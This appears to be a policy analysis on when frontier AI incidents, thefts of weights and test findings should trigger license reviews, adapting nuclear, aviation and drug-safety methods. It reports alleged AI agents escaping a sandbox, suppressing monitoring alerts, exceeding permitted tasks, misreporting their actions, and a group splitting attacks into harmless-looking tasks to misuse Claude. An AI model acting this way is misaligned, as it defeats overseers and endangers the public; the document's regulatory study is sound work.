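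The decline is probably real, although the early counts are imperfect. In the 1970s and 1980s, reviewers usually screened out failures that left a backup working, so the NRC now thinks it undercounted precursors. The NRC also used simplified calculations until 1992, which may have overstated the risk of some events.

From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the program's history. Two of them, both of which began with a loss of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. If AI near misses are similarly uneven, a developer's incident count would be a poor measure of its risk, and an authority could learn more by studying the worst two than by counting them all.

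### Civil aviation's definition in words

Air accident investigators classify near misses using a verbal definition rather than a formula. Their term "serious incident" comes from aviation law and is unrelated to the same term in the EU AI Act. The UK government's *Definition of aircraft accident and serious incident*, which follows the international wording, defines it as an incident "involving circumstances indicating that there was a high probability of an accident". According to a note in the international standard, which Godley (2020) reproduces in a presentation, a serious incident differs from an accident only in its result.

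Lists of examples make the phrase easier to apply. The list in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) includes near collisions that required an avoiding maneuver and flights that only just missed the ground. Hong Kong's air accident investigators, the AAIA, also explain how to judge probability. They ask what the most credible accident would have been and how effective the remaining defenses were, and they treat the probability as potentially high if few or no defenses remained. This is similar to the NRC's reasoning but involves no calculation.

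The aviation definition covers less than the NRC's. For a crewed aircraft, the event must happen between the time someone boards to fly and the time everyone has left. A cracked part that mechanics find in the hangar does not count, even if the crack is very dangerous. Under the NRC's definition, a reactor operator's discovery of a dead generator can be a precursor even though nothing else happened. An AI rule in the aviation style would need a separate clause to cover safeguards that had failed without any model exploiting the failure.

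Words also leave room for disagreement. Australia warned in a paper for ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, that in practice each state decides how to classify incidents, so some of these incidents may go uninvestigated. According to Godley, ICAO had already recognized that states were investigating fewer of them than expected.

### Scoring the escape of September 20

On September 20, 2026, an agent based on one of OpenAI's unreleased research models allegedly escaped its sandbox (an isolated virtual computer that limits what a model's actions can affect) during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI had already tightened its security after the attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California's complaint says OpenAI detected the behavior within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically,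 and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these allegations, and IBTimes UK mentions no harm from the event.

A scorer first has to say what disaster the agent might have caused. SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, is one possible choice. The isolation failed and no automatic stop worked, so both get a probability of 1. That leaves three safeguards:

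- human reviewers, who might not have intervened before the agent attacked someone;
- the agent's training, which might not have kept it from attacking;
- the defenses of outside systems, which might not have kept the damage below the threshold.

The probabilities in the table are illustrative, as are all the AI probabilities that follow. Nobody has measured the real ones.

| Remaining safeguard | Chance of failure if the safeguards are independent | Chance of failure if one failure makes the others likelier |
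|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The agent's training | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Outside defenses | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | **0.0015** | **0.075** |

The score is about 1 in 670 if the safeguards are independent and about 1 in 13, roughly fifty times higher, if they are not. The higher figures assume that the reviewers have already failed. They might have failed because the agent was hiding what it did, and such an agent is probably also more willing to attack. If it is skilled enough to fool its developer, it may also be able to get past other companies' defenses.

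Both scores exceed 0.001, the NRC's cut-off for a significant precursor, but the NRC chose that number for core damage. A frontier license would need a cut-off suited to its own disaster. The choice of disaster matters as much as the probabilities. If the statute defined the disaster as any break-in at an outside organization, rather than a catastrophe, the September escape would score much higher, and the July attack on Hugging Face would score 1.

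### When many small risks add up

Even if every near miss has a low score, a developer that has enough of them may be running a substantial risk. Suppose 80 independent events each had a 0.001 chance of ending in disaster. The chance that at least one would have done so is

> 1 − (1 − 0.001)^80 ≈ 0.077, or about 8%.

The number 80 comes from the losses of control that California alleges. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been trivial, so the average score could be far below 0.001.

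It could also be above 0.001 because of one high-risk event. If 79 of the events carried almost no risk and the other scored 0.075, the total would be nearly the same. The two patterns call for different responses, because a developer with 80 similar escapes probably has a weak testing process, while a developer with one high-risk escape may need to stop using a particular model.

A license could therefore limit the sum of a developer's scores over a year as well as any single score. The 8% figure assumes that the events are independent, but even if they share a cause, the chance of at least one disaster cannot exceed the sum of their scores, which is 0.08 here. Shared causes would instead make a developer that had one disaster more likely to have several.

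### Estimating without an agreed risk model

The most basic objection is that there is no agreed model of how an AI incident becomes a catastrophe. The NRC has a model for each plant and decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail. For a frontier model, the authority would have to estimate how likely an escaped agent is to attack a stranger's computer, and the answer probably depends on the model, the task and how its developer trained it. There are also few records to draw on. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, noted that existing databases of AI incidents did not track near misses, and proposed that developers report them.

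An authority could ask several experts for ranges instead of a single number. For the September event, they might put the reviewers' chance of failing at between 0.1 and 0.5, the training's at between 0.02 and 0.5, and the outside defenses' at between 0.01 and 0.5. The score would then fall anywhere from 0.00002 to 0.125, a more than 6,000-fold difference. These ranges honestly reflect the experts' uncertainty, but the authority could not tell from them whether the event had passed a limit of 0.001. It would review almost every event if it acted on the highest estimate and almost none if it acted on the lowest.

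A developer can often replay an AI near miss, which engineers could not do with the Browns Ferry fire. The developer copies the model and repeats the escape in a sealed imitation of the internet. If the agent goes on to attack a simulated company in 40 of 1,000 runs, the authority has a starting estimate of 0.04 for the chance that the model's training fails to prevent an attack after an escape. This estimate could be badly wrong, because models may behave differently if they recognize the imitation, but it is still better than a guess. The authority could require such replays before it accepts a low score.

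The NRC's history also suggests that a program can be useful before its models are good. The NRC published its first major report in 1982, ten years before it had the first versions of its current plant models. However, its analysts started with a detailed study of how reactors fail and a single well-defined disaster to measure against, and AI analysts have neither.

### Safeguards that share weaknesses or come under attack

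The fiftyfold gap in the September example came entirely from assumptions about dependence. Reactors have this problem too, since one flood or one maintenance mistake can disable several pumps, and the NRC uses real events to correct how its models handle shared causes. Shared causes may be more common in AI. A developer might use one model to monitor another that has almost the same training, so both could miss the same thing. It might also run its agents and its monitoring tools on one network, so a stolen password could compromise both.

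The authority could count two safeguards as one unless the developer had shown, before the incident, that they shared no model, network or credentials. This would make some scores too high, but it would also give developers a reason to build independent safeguards.

A harder problem is that an agent may search for ways around a safeguard, as OpenAI's agents did. An agent could make many attempts in two hours, so a safeguard that stops most of them can still be almost useless. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is more than 99%.

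OpenAI's statements support this objection. After the July attack, it said that highly capable agents "are now able to work around technical controls", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to the complaint, as reported in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, OpenAI said in early October that it had discovered that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A monitor's usual reliability is a poor guide to its chance of catching an agent that can switch it off.

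The best reply is to score a safeguard by how it performs against a determined opponent, and to give it no credit once a model has shown it can defeat that safeguard. In the September example, if the reviewers depended on alerts that the agent could have suppressed, their chance of failing would rise from 0.3 to 1, and the higher score would rise from 0.075 to 0.25. This method is rough and would sometimes exaggerate the danger from an agent that isn't trying to attack anything, but it seems better than using reliability figures from ordinary operation.

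### Who should do the scoring

A developer that scored its own near misses could lower the scores without obviously lying. In the September example, it might argue that the independent chances of failure were really 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. Each change would be hard to disprove, but together they would reduce the score from 0.0015, which is above the NRC's cut-off for a significant precursor, to 0.0001, which is a tenth of the cut-off.

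NRC staff, not reactor operators, do the scoring. A second analyst checks it, and the operator gets 30 days to comment on a preliminary finding that an event was a precursor. If the operator argues that another system would have saved the plant, it has to show that the system was in place at the time, that staff had written procedures and training for it, and that there was time to use it. An AI authority could copy these rules almost unchanged. For example, a developer could not claim credit for an emergency shutdown that it had planned but never installed.

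The developer would still hold most of the evidence, so the authority would need direct access to logs and models. The conflict of interest would remain if the authority hired its analysts from the companies it licensed or relied on the developer's staff to run every replay.

Scores may also become less reliable if a license depends on them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out that systems that aim at both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often require opposite designs. People are more open about a near miss if it can't be used to punish them. The NRC's commissioners seem to have had a related concern in 1998, when they moved the precursor program to the agency's research office but told staff to keep its work independent of licensing functions.

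The program's main purpose has been to estimate the risk from all operating plants together, and it was also not designed to judge individual licensees. The NRC used it to check progress toward a goal of zero significant precursors a year. A score that is good enough to show that an industry is getting safer can still be a poor basis for reopening one company's license.

### Ranking events, and a scale without probabilities

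Ranking requires less accuracy than a numerical trigger. If analysts overestimate every score by a factor of ten, the order stays the same and the authority still examines the worst event first. The NRC describes its program as a way to identify, document and rank the events most likely to have led to core damage had more equipment failed. The ranking can be wrong when the errors differ between events. For example, an escape in which the remaining safeguards were closely linked could rank fifty places too low if analysts treated those safeguards as independent.

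A ranking alone also can't determine when to open a review, because some event tops the list even in a very safe year. To decide that, an authority could use a scale of a few levels, in the style of Hong Kong's air investigators. The authority would rate each event by how many working defenses were left, without claiming to know the probability that each defense would fail.

| Level | What remained between the event and disaster | Example |
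|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least two tested safeguards that did not depend on each other | A model under test downloads a software manual; an engineer stops the run, and a separate automatic cut-off was ready |
| 2 | One tested safeguard | The September escape, if human reviewers were the only one left |
| 3 | Only untested safeguards, other people's defenses, or the model's own choices | The July attack, which Hugging Face detected before OpenAI did |

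A statute could require a review after any level 3 event or after three level 2 events within a year. The developer and the authority would still argue about whether a safeguard had been tested, but they could settle much of that argument with records from before the event. They could not use such records to settle whether the probability of disaster was 0.0008 or 0.0012.

The scale is cruder than a score. A narrow escape from a $1 billion loss gets the same level as a narrow escape from a pandemic, unless the drafter adds a separate scale for the size of the disaster. Levels also can't be multiplied or added, so the scale can't produce a combined figure like the 8% for 80 small events. An authority could make up for this by calculating rough scores for the level 2 events and tracking their total, even if that total had no legal effect.

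## Deciding when danger is enough without harm

Analysts can score a near miss because the event is over and they know which safeguards failed. After a theft of model weights, the break-in may be over, but the harm could come next week, in three years or never. If a developer discovers during testing that its model is dangerous, there is no event to score. A drafter still has to decide whether such a theft or discovery should trigger a license review, and how much evidence of danger the authority needs.

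### A theft of weights, before anyone knows the outcome

The NRC's calculation for broken equipment depends on how long the equipment was out of service, but a theft has no comparable end date. Suppose a stolen copy of a model has a 0.1% chance each month of contributing to a catastrophe, and the months are independent. The total chance is about 1.2% over one year and 5.8% over five, so the score depends heavily on how far ahead the analyst looks.

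The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both avoid this calculation, but they lead to opposite results. Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that someone has copied the weights of its best model to an unknown server. By March 6, nobody has identified the thief or found any sign that the copy has hurt anyone.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives the developer five days from learning of the theft to send the AI Office a first report, so the report is due on March 6. This assumes that the Code covers thefts that have not yet led to a harm listed in the AI Act, which is debatable. Under SB 53, the developer has nothing to report that day, because the law's incident category for model weights requires a death or an injury.

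The Code's wording also doesn't quite fit the theft of a model. The five-day deadline applies if the involvement of the developer's model "led to" a serious cybersecurity breach, but a model copied by a human thief did not cause the theft. A developer might argue that the deadline covers only models that copy themselves out. The argument is weak, because the glossary expressly includes copying by an "unauthorised actor", but a license rule could avoid it by naming theft.

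The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) has a more serious gap. Its 24-hour reporting deadline for imminent risks of death or serious physical injury applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. Suppose the police warn the developer on March 4 that the thief plans to use the copy in an attack on a hospital the next day. The theft would not become a critical safety incident until it killed or injured someone, so the warning would not trigger the deadline. If a patient then died, the developer would normally have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. It might never discover that its model was involved, because the thief would be running the copy on machines that the developer can't monitor.

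The Code is better suited to a long period of uncertainty. The developer can state in its first report that it does not yet know what harm has resulted, and it must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. But an incident counts as resolved once the developer has acted to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A developer that had secured its servers might claim to have done this even though the thief still had the copy.

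A license rule could instead treat the developer's security and the fate of the copy as separate matters. The theft would immediately open a review of the security. In the meantime, the developer would have to

- report which model the thief took, what dangerous abilities tests had found in it, and which safeguards the copy lacks;
- preserve its logs;
- show that its other weights are not exposed to the same weakness, or move them;
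- look for signs that someone is using the copy, and report to the authority every four weeks.

The authority could probably judge the developer's security within a few months, because most of the evidence would be in the developer's systems. It would be unfair to keep the license in doubt for years because a thief might still act. If the copy later caused harm and the authority learned something new about the developer's conduct, it could reopen the license review. The regular reports could continue until the developer showed that no copy was left, or until freely available models could do the same things.

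### A danger discovered in testing

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent at difficult tasks and keeping it from acting without permission. Neither article describes any harm from these faults.

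The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than two older models (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). In its own safety overview, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those older models, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. Both claims could be true, because the tests differed. But if test findings can trigger a license review, the statute has to specify whose tests count.

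The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, calls such discoveries AI hazards. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard as one that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Hazards include near misses and risks that have not yet produced any event.

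The OECD's monitoring website applied this distinction to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, before its release, when OpenAI's tests suggested that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) labels the finding a hazard because nobody had reported any harm. The reasoning for the label is AI-generated and is not the OECD's official view, but it follows the definition closely.

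The hazard category is useful for collecting warnings but too broad to trigger a review, because the word "plausibly" in its definition sets no minimum probability. Almost any model that is good at finding software flaws could plausibly lead to harm.

US nuclear law has a narrower test. Part 21 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers defects in parts that matter for safety, even defects that have not caused an accident. Under eCFR's *§ 21.3 Definitions*, the main kind of defect exists when a part departs from its technical requirements and an evaluation finds that the departure could create a "substantial safety hazard". Such a hazard is a loss of safety function that amounts to "a major reduction in the degree of protection provided to public health and safety". Under *10 CFR 21.1*, a responsible person who learns of such a defect must notify the NRC immediately, unless they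 know the NRC already has adequate information about it.

Suppose a license requires a model's filter to block at least 98% of test requests for help with weapons, and new tests show that it blocks only 70%. The shortfall is a departure from the requirements. If the filter is the main barrier between the public and that help, the shortfall is also a major reduction in protection, even if no user has yet made a dangerous request. The reduction may not be major if a second, independent filter catches nearly everything the first one misses.

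Part 21 also suggests how to treat an unreleased model. A departure in a supplied part counts as a defect only after the supplier delivers the part to a purchaser. By analogy, a developer that finds a fault and cancels the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1, would have no defect to report. The analogy works only if the model stays contained. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so an AI version of the rule should count internal use with access to real systems as delivery.

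### What each standard requires as proof

Some AI proposals set a much higher standard. A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only a federal judge could halt the model, at the request of the Department of Commerce.

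The table shows how the wording of five standards applies to the March theft and the faulty filter, leaving aside the other conditions in each law or bill.

| Standard | What someone must show | Theft by an unknown thief | Filter that blocks 70% instead of 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could plausibly lead to harm (OECD) | A believable path to harm | Met | Met |
| Substantial safety hazard (Part 21) | A major loss of protection, but no particular accident or date | Probably met | Met, unless other safeguards make up for it |
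| Materially increased catastrophic risk (SB 53, for deception) | A significant rise in the risk of a disaster above SB 53's threshold | Probably met if the model is very capable | Depends on what the model can do and who uses it |
| Foreseeable, near-term risk (Anthropic's draft) | A path to a disaster of similar size, and reason to expect it soon | Doubtful without evidence about the thief | Doubtful |
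| Imminent risk (SB 53's 24-hour deadline; the FRONTIER Act's suspension power) | Harm that is about to happen | Not met without evidence of a planned attack | Not met unless someone is already exploiting the gap |

A high standard is easier to defend for an order that takes a product off the market than for a review that may change nothing. A requirement that danger be imminent suits an emergency suspension, but a review takes weeks and would come too late if the authority first had to prove that the thief was about to attack. "Materially increased" has the same problem as SB 1047's test, which is that somebody has to estimate a change in risk.

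"Substantial safety hazard" seems the best of the five for a review. The authority would need to show what a safeguard was supposed to do and how far it fell short, and test results could often establish both. Lawyers would still argue about what counts as a "major" reduction.

The standard is harder to apply when a test reveals a new ability instead of a weak safeguard. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. No safeguard had weakened, and AISI had tested the model without the protections in its public version. But if the authority had granted a license on the assumption that the model could not do this, the public would be less protected than the authority had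 believed. The statute should say that such an error meets the standard.

### Should a finding reopen a license?

The case for counting findings is that they can arrive before the model reaches the public, when it is easiest to fix or withhold. If GPT-6.1 had gone on sale in October, its tendency to exceed its authority and misreport its actions might have been discovered when it harmed a customer. A licensing authority that requires developers to test for such faults but can't respond until harm occurs gets much less from the tests than it could.

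The argument against reviewing a license over danger alone is that developers who test more will find more faults. Suppose two developers have equally faulty models, and each test has a 2% chance of revealing a fault. One developer runs 500 tests and can expect about 10 findings. The other runs 20 and has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of finding nothing. If each finding opened a review, the careful developer would face about ten reviews, while the careless one would probably face none. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes a hazard, which is a condition of the system, from the events that may follow when something outside the system is exposed to it. A developer that finds a hazard and keeps the model contained has prevented those events.

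The authority could reduce this unfairness by requiring every licensee to run the same tests, or by having a body like AISI run them. The number of findings would then depend more on the models than on how hard each developer had looked. Developers would still have a reason to avoid voluntary tests, which may be the most likely to reveal a danger nobody had thought of.

A compromise is to reopen the license only if the developer hid a finding or failed to act on it. A clause might read:

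> A test finding triggers a review only if the licensee did not report it to the authority within 10 days, or released or kept using the model without first taking the steps its license requires after such a finding.

Under this clause, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 would probably not have led to a review if OpenAI told the authority in time and restricted its own use of the model. The same goes for its August finding about GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, expanded its safety testing, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. But a developer that saw the same results, said nothing and released the model on schedule would face a review before anyone was hurt.

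The compromise depends on developers having a duty to disclose their findings, which SB 53 only partly imposes. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, but a developer can often comply by saying nothing. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new model. That duty would not have applied to GPT-6.1, because OpenAI never deployed it. A licensing authority would also need the results for models that developers withhold, and some way to check them, such as access to test logs.

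"Failed to act" also needs a definition. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes how they will respond. A license could make those responses binding, so the authority would not have to decide, after a finding, what a reasonable developer should have done. The authority would have to approve the responses first, or developers could promise very little.

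The compromise works less well when a developer acts on a finding but the danger remains. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published its result. OpenAI said the release included stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help. If that is right, it had arguably acted. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by warning that some British business networks could now be at risk, and it is uncertain whether any safeguard will hold for as long as the model is on sale. In such a case, the authority should be able to review the license conditions, including who may use the model, even if the developer has done nothing wrong.

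## Deciding whether the model caused the harm

Under a harm-based trigger, the authority has to find that someone suffered a listed harm and that the licensee's model caused it. Causation was easy to establish in the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI's agents acted without human direction. It is much harder to establish when a person sets out to do harm and uses a model in the process.

Suppose a criminal asks chatbots from two developers how to exploit a flaw in a water company's billing system, and both give her a working answer. She then carries out the attack with a free hacking tool. A security blog had already explained part of the method. Each developer can blame the criminal, the other developer's chatbot, the tool or the blog, and each would be partly right.

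A drafter has to choose a causal test, which defines what kind of link between the model and the harm is enough, and a standard of proof, which defines how sure the authority must be that the link exists.

### Four causal tests

| Test | What the authority has to find | Result for each chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | The harm would not have happened without this model | Not met, because the other chatbot's answer would have been enough |
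| Material contribution | The model played a significant part in the harm | Probably met |
| "Directly or indirectly" (EU AI Act) | The model led to the harm, perhaps through other people's decisions | Doubtful, for the same reason as but-for |
| Raised probability | The model made the harm more likely | Met if the comparison is with no chatbot at all, but not if it is with the other chatbot alone |

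Courts usually use the but-for test in negligence cases, and it doesn't require the model to be the only cause. Field Law's *Stacey Estate v Lukenchuk* describes a Canadian ruling that applied the but-for test and required the plaintiff to prove only that the defendant's wrong contributed to a death. So the criminal's own decision to attack would not clear the developers. The test fails because either source of help would have been enough without the other. It would therefore clear both developers, even though the criminal needed one of the two sources.

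The European Commission's draft guidance still applies a but-for test, although the EU wording sounds looser. The guidance relaxes the test slightly by asking whether the harm would have occurred "in its concrete form". If the criminal would otherwise have attacked a month later and stolen different records, a developer could hardly argue that the same harm would have happened anyway. Taken too literally, the phrase would make almost any help a cause, since most help changes some detail of an attack.

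Raised probability is the easiest test to meet, so it needs a minimum increase in risk. A model that teaches chemistry well presumably makes poisonings very slightly more likely, and no authority should review a license over that. Material contribution seems the best of the four tests for triggering a review because it handles cases with several sources of help, though the statute would need examples of what counts as material.

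### SB 53's exclusions

California's SB 53 uses material contribution in its definition of catastrophic risk and adds exclusions that address some of the developers' excuses. One exclusion covers information that a model outputs if the public can already get it in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). Legislators added this exclusion by amendment, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

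The condition about foundation models matters most. A developer can cite a textbook or a blog in its defense, but not a competitor's chatbot. Otherwise, developers could excuse their models by citing each other's, and the excuse would grow stronger as more models became dangerous.

"Substantially similar form" is less clear. A model might combine public facts from 50 scattered papers into a working plan that was not itself public, and that plan may be what the attacker lacked. The natural reading is that the exclusion doesn't apply, but a drafter could say so expressly. The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't apply when an agent carries out the attack itself, even if the instructions were online.

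The other relevant exclusion covers harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, if a hospital's scheduling program uses a model to write reminder emails and crashes because of a database fault, the developer is not responsible for the missed appointments. The exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

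Neither exclusion applies to SB 53's incident categories for stolen weights and loss of control. For those, the California Legislature used "results in" and "causing" without defining either. SB 53 therefore contains three versions of the causal link, and a licensing statute should choose one.

### Calculating the probability of causation

If the authority knows how much a model raises the risk of a harm, it can estimate the chance that the model was a but-for cause in a particular case. The formula is

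> Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

where RR, the risk ratio, is the risk with the model divided by the risk without it.

Suppose help from a model raises an attack's chance of success from 5% to 8%. RR is 8/5 = 1.6, and the formula gives 0.6/1.6 = 37.5%. Out of 1,000 similar attacks, 50 would succeed without the model and 80 with it. Thirty of those 80 successful attacks, or 37.5%, would have failed without the model, but nobody can tell which thirty. For any one successful attack, the model was probably not a but-for cause, even though it raised the number of successes by 60%.

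The result exceeds 50% only when the model more than doubles the risk. If a statute requires a but-for cause on the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", a model that reliably makes attacks 60% more likely to succeed would never trigger a review on this evidence alone. The authority could be almost certain that the model raised the risk and still be unable to prove that it caused any particular attack.

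The formula can also understate a model's role because it assumes that the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose bad advice from the model ruined 10 of the 50 attacks that would have worked anyway. Then only 40 of the 80 successes would have happened without the model, so it caused the other 40, or 50%.

A bigger omission is that a model may persuade people to attempt an attack. If half of the attackers would not have tried without the model, the risk without it falls from 5% to 2.5%. RR then rises to 3.2 and the probability of causation to about 69%. An experiment that gives everyone the same task can't measure this effect, because participants attempt the task with or without the model.

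### What evidence the authority would need

The developer's logs can show what a user asked, what the model answered, and when. Forensic traces on the victim's machines show what the attacker did, and investigators can check whether the commands match the model's output. Interviews may reveal what else the attacker had read and whether they had another plan, though attackers have reasons to lie and some die before they can be interviewed.

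Estimating the risk without the model requires other evidence, such as an uplift trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without the model and compare success rates. The participants are not real attackers, and researchers have to replace dangerous tasks with harmless substitutes. Small effects are also hard to detect. A trial would need roughly 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a 5% success rate from an 8% one.

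Logs are useful only if they are preserved. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes of an incident. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, such alterations include changing log files and disabling monitoring tools. A license should require frontier developers to give the same notice.

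If a developer has published a model's weights, much of this evidence doesn't exist. As with a stolen copy, the developer has no logs of what people do with the model on their own computers. Users can also retrain the model and remove its safeguards, which leaves a dispute over whose model it was. Investigators might find a copy on a seized computer, possibly with saved conversations. Researchers can still run uplift trials, and these are easier to run than on a hosted model that its developer has since changed. But a trial shows only what the model could have contributed.

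A trigger that requires proof of causation would therefore apply mostly to developers that keep good logs. An authority could reduce this unfairness by measuring uplift before the developer publishes the weights, since it will have little chance of tracing individual harms to the model afterward.

### GTG-1002: most of the work, but perhaps not a but-for cause

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

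The group's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human worked for two to ten minutes.

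Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but that share is not the probability that AI caused the harm. GTG-1002 was well resourced and relied mainly on open-source hacking tools, so it might have broken into the same organizations with more staff or another company's model. Claude also slowed the group down at times by exaggerating its findings and inventing data.

Material contribution is much easier to determine. Claude performed most of the steps in the intrusions, at a speed Anthropic considers physically impossible for humans. SB 53's exclusion for public information would not apply, because Claude did far more than supply information. An authority could find material contribution without knowing what the group would have done otherwise.

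The evidence is limited because it all comes from Anthropic. The company could see only how the group used Claude, so it could not rule out that the group also used other models.

### Tumbler Ridge: a contested cause among many

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police, and she opened a second account.

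Families of the victims began suing OpenAI in US federal court in April, claiming wrongful death, negligence and product liability, as WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026) reports. The province has also sued, and by November there were 41 suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026).

The plaintiffs allege two different causes: the design of the product and OpenAI's decision not to tell the police. A complaint quoted by Michigan Public (2026) alleges that OpenAI built its model GPT-4o to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that a safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders overruled the team. OpenAI responds that the account did not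 meet its threshold for a referral, and it denies that the executive named in the suits took part in the decision.

Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which reviewed parts of the chat history, reports that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar practical help with firearms, sometimes after first refusing, and advised her on how to avoid its safeguards. But there are other possible causes. She had a history of psychiatric hospitalizations. US prosecutors have also charged another person with conspiracy for allegedly giving her advice and money. The defendant has pleaded not guilty.

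OpenAI argues that the logs are evidence against ChatGPT having caused the harm. It told the court that Van Rootselaar's use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November 2025, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because someone who already has the help she needs may ask fewer questions. Mother Jones also reports that Van Rootselaar discussed schools as possible targets, which she could have done without naming this one.

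The claim that OpenAI's silence contributed to the attack depends on what the police would have done with a warning. BC Injury Law describes a simpler case from a Canadian court. A bakery had failed to keep a warning sign readable, but the customer who fell had not been looking at it, so a readable sign would have made no difference. OpenAI could similarly argue that a referral would not have stopped the attack. The plaintiffs can answer that the police would have had eight months to act.

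OpenAI and British Columbia even disagree about where the evidence is. OpenAI wants the cases moved to Canada because much of the evidence on causation is in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The province replies that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026). Both are probably right, because the logs show what help the shooter received, while police, doctors and teachers know more about what she would have done without it.

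OpenAI has also asked the judge to dismiss the suits. It argues that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech and that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. A court could accept either argument without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths, so a licensing authority shouldn't wait for a verdict.

### Borrowing from drug safety

Drug regulators face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, since the disease or another drug may be responsible. They collect reports before anyone has proved the cause. In US drug trials, a reaction counts as suspected if there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. Assessors then grade how likely it is that the drug was the cause. The table adapts a widely used scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, with simplified criteria.

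| Grade | For a drug | For a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the reaction, and it fades when the patient stops the drug | Logs and traces connect the model to each main step, and the attacker had no other way to succeed |
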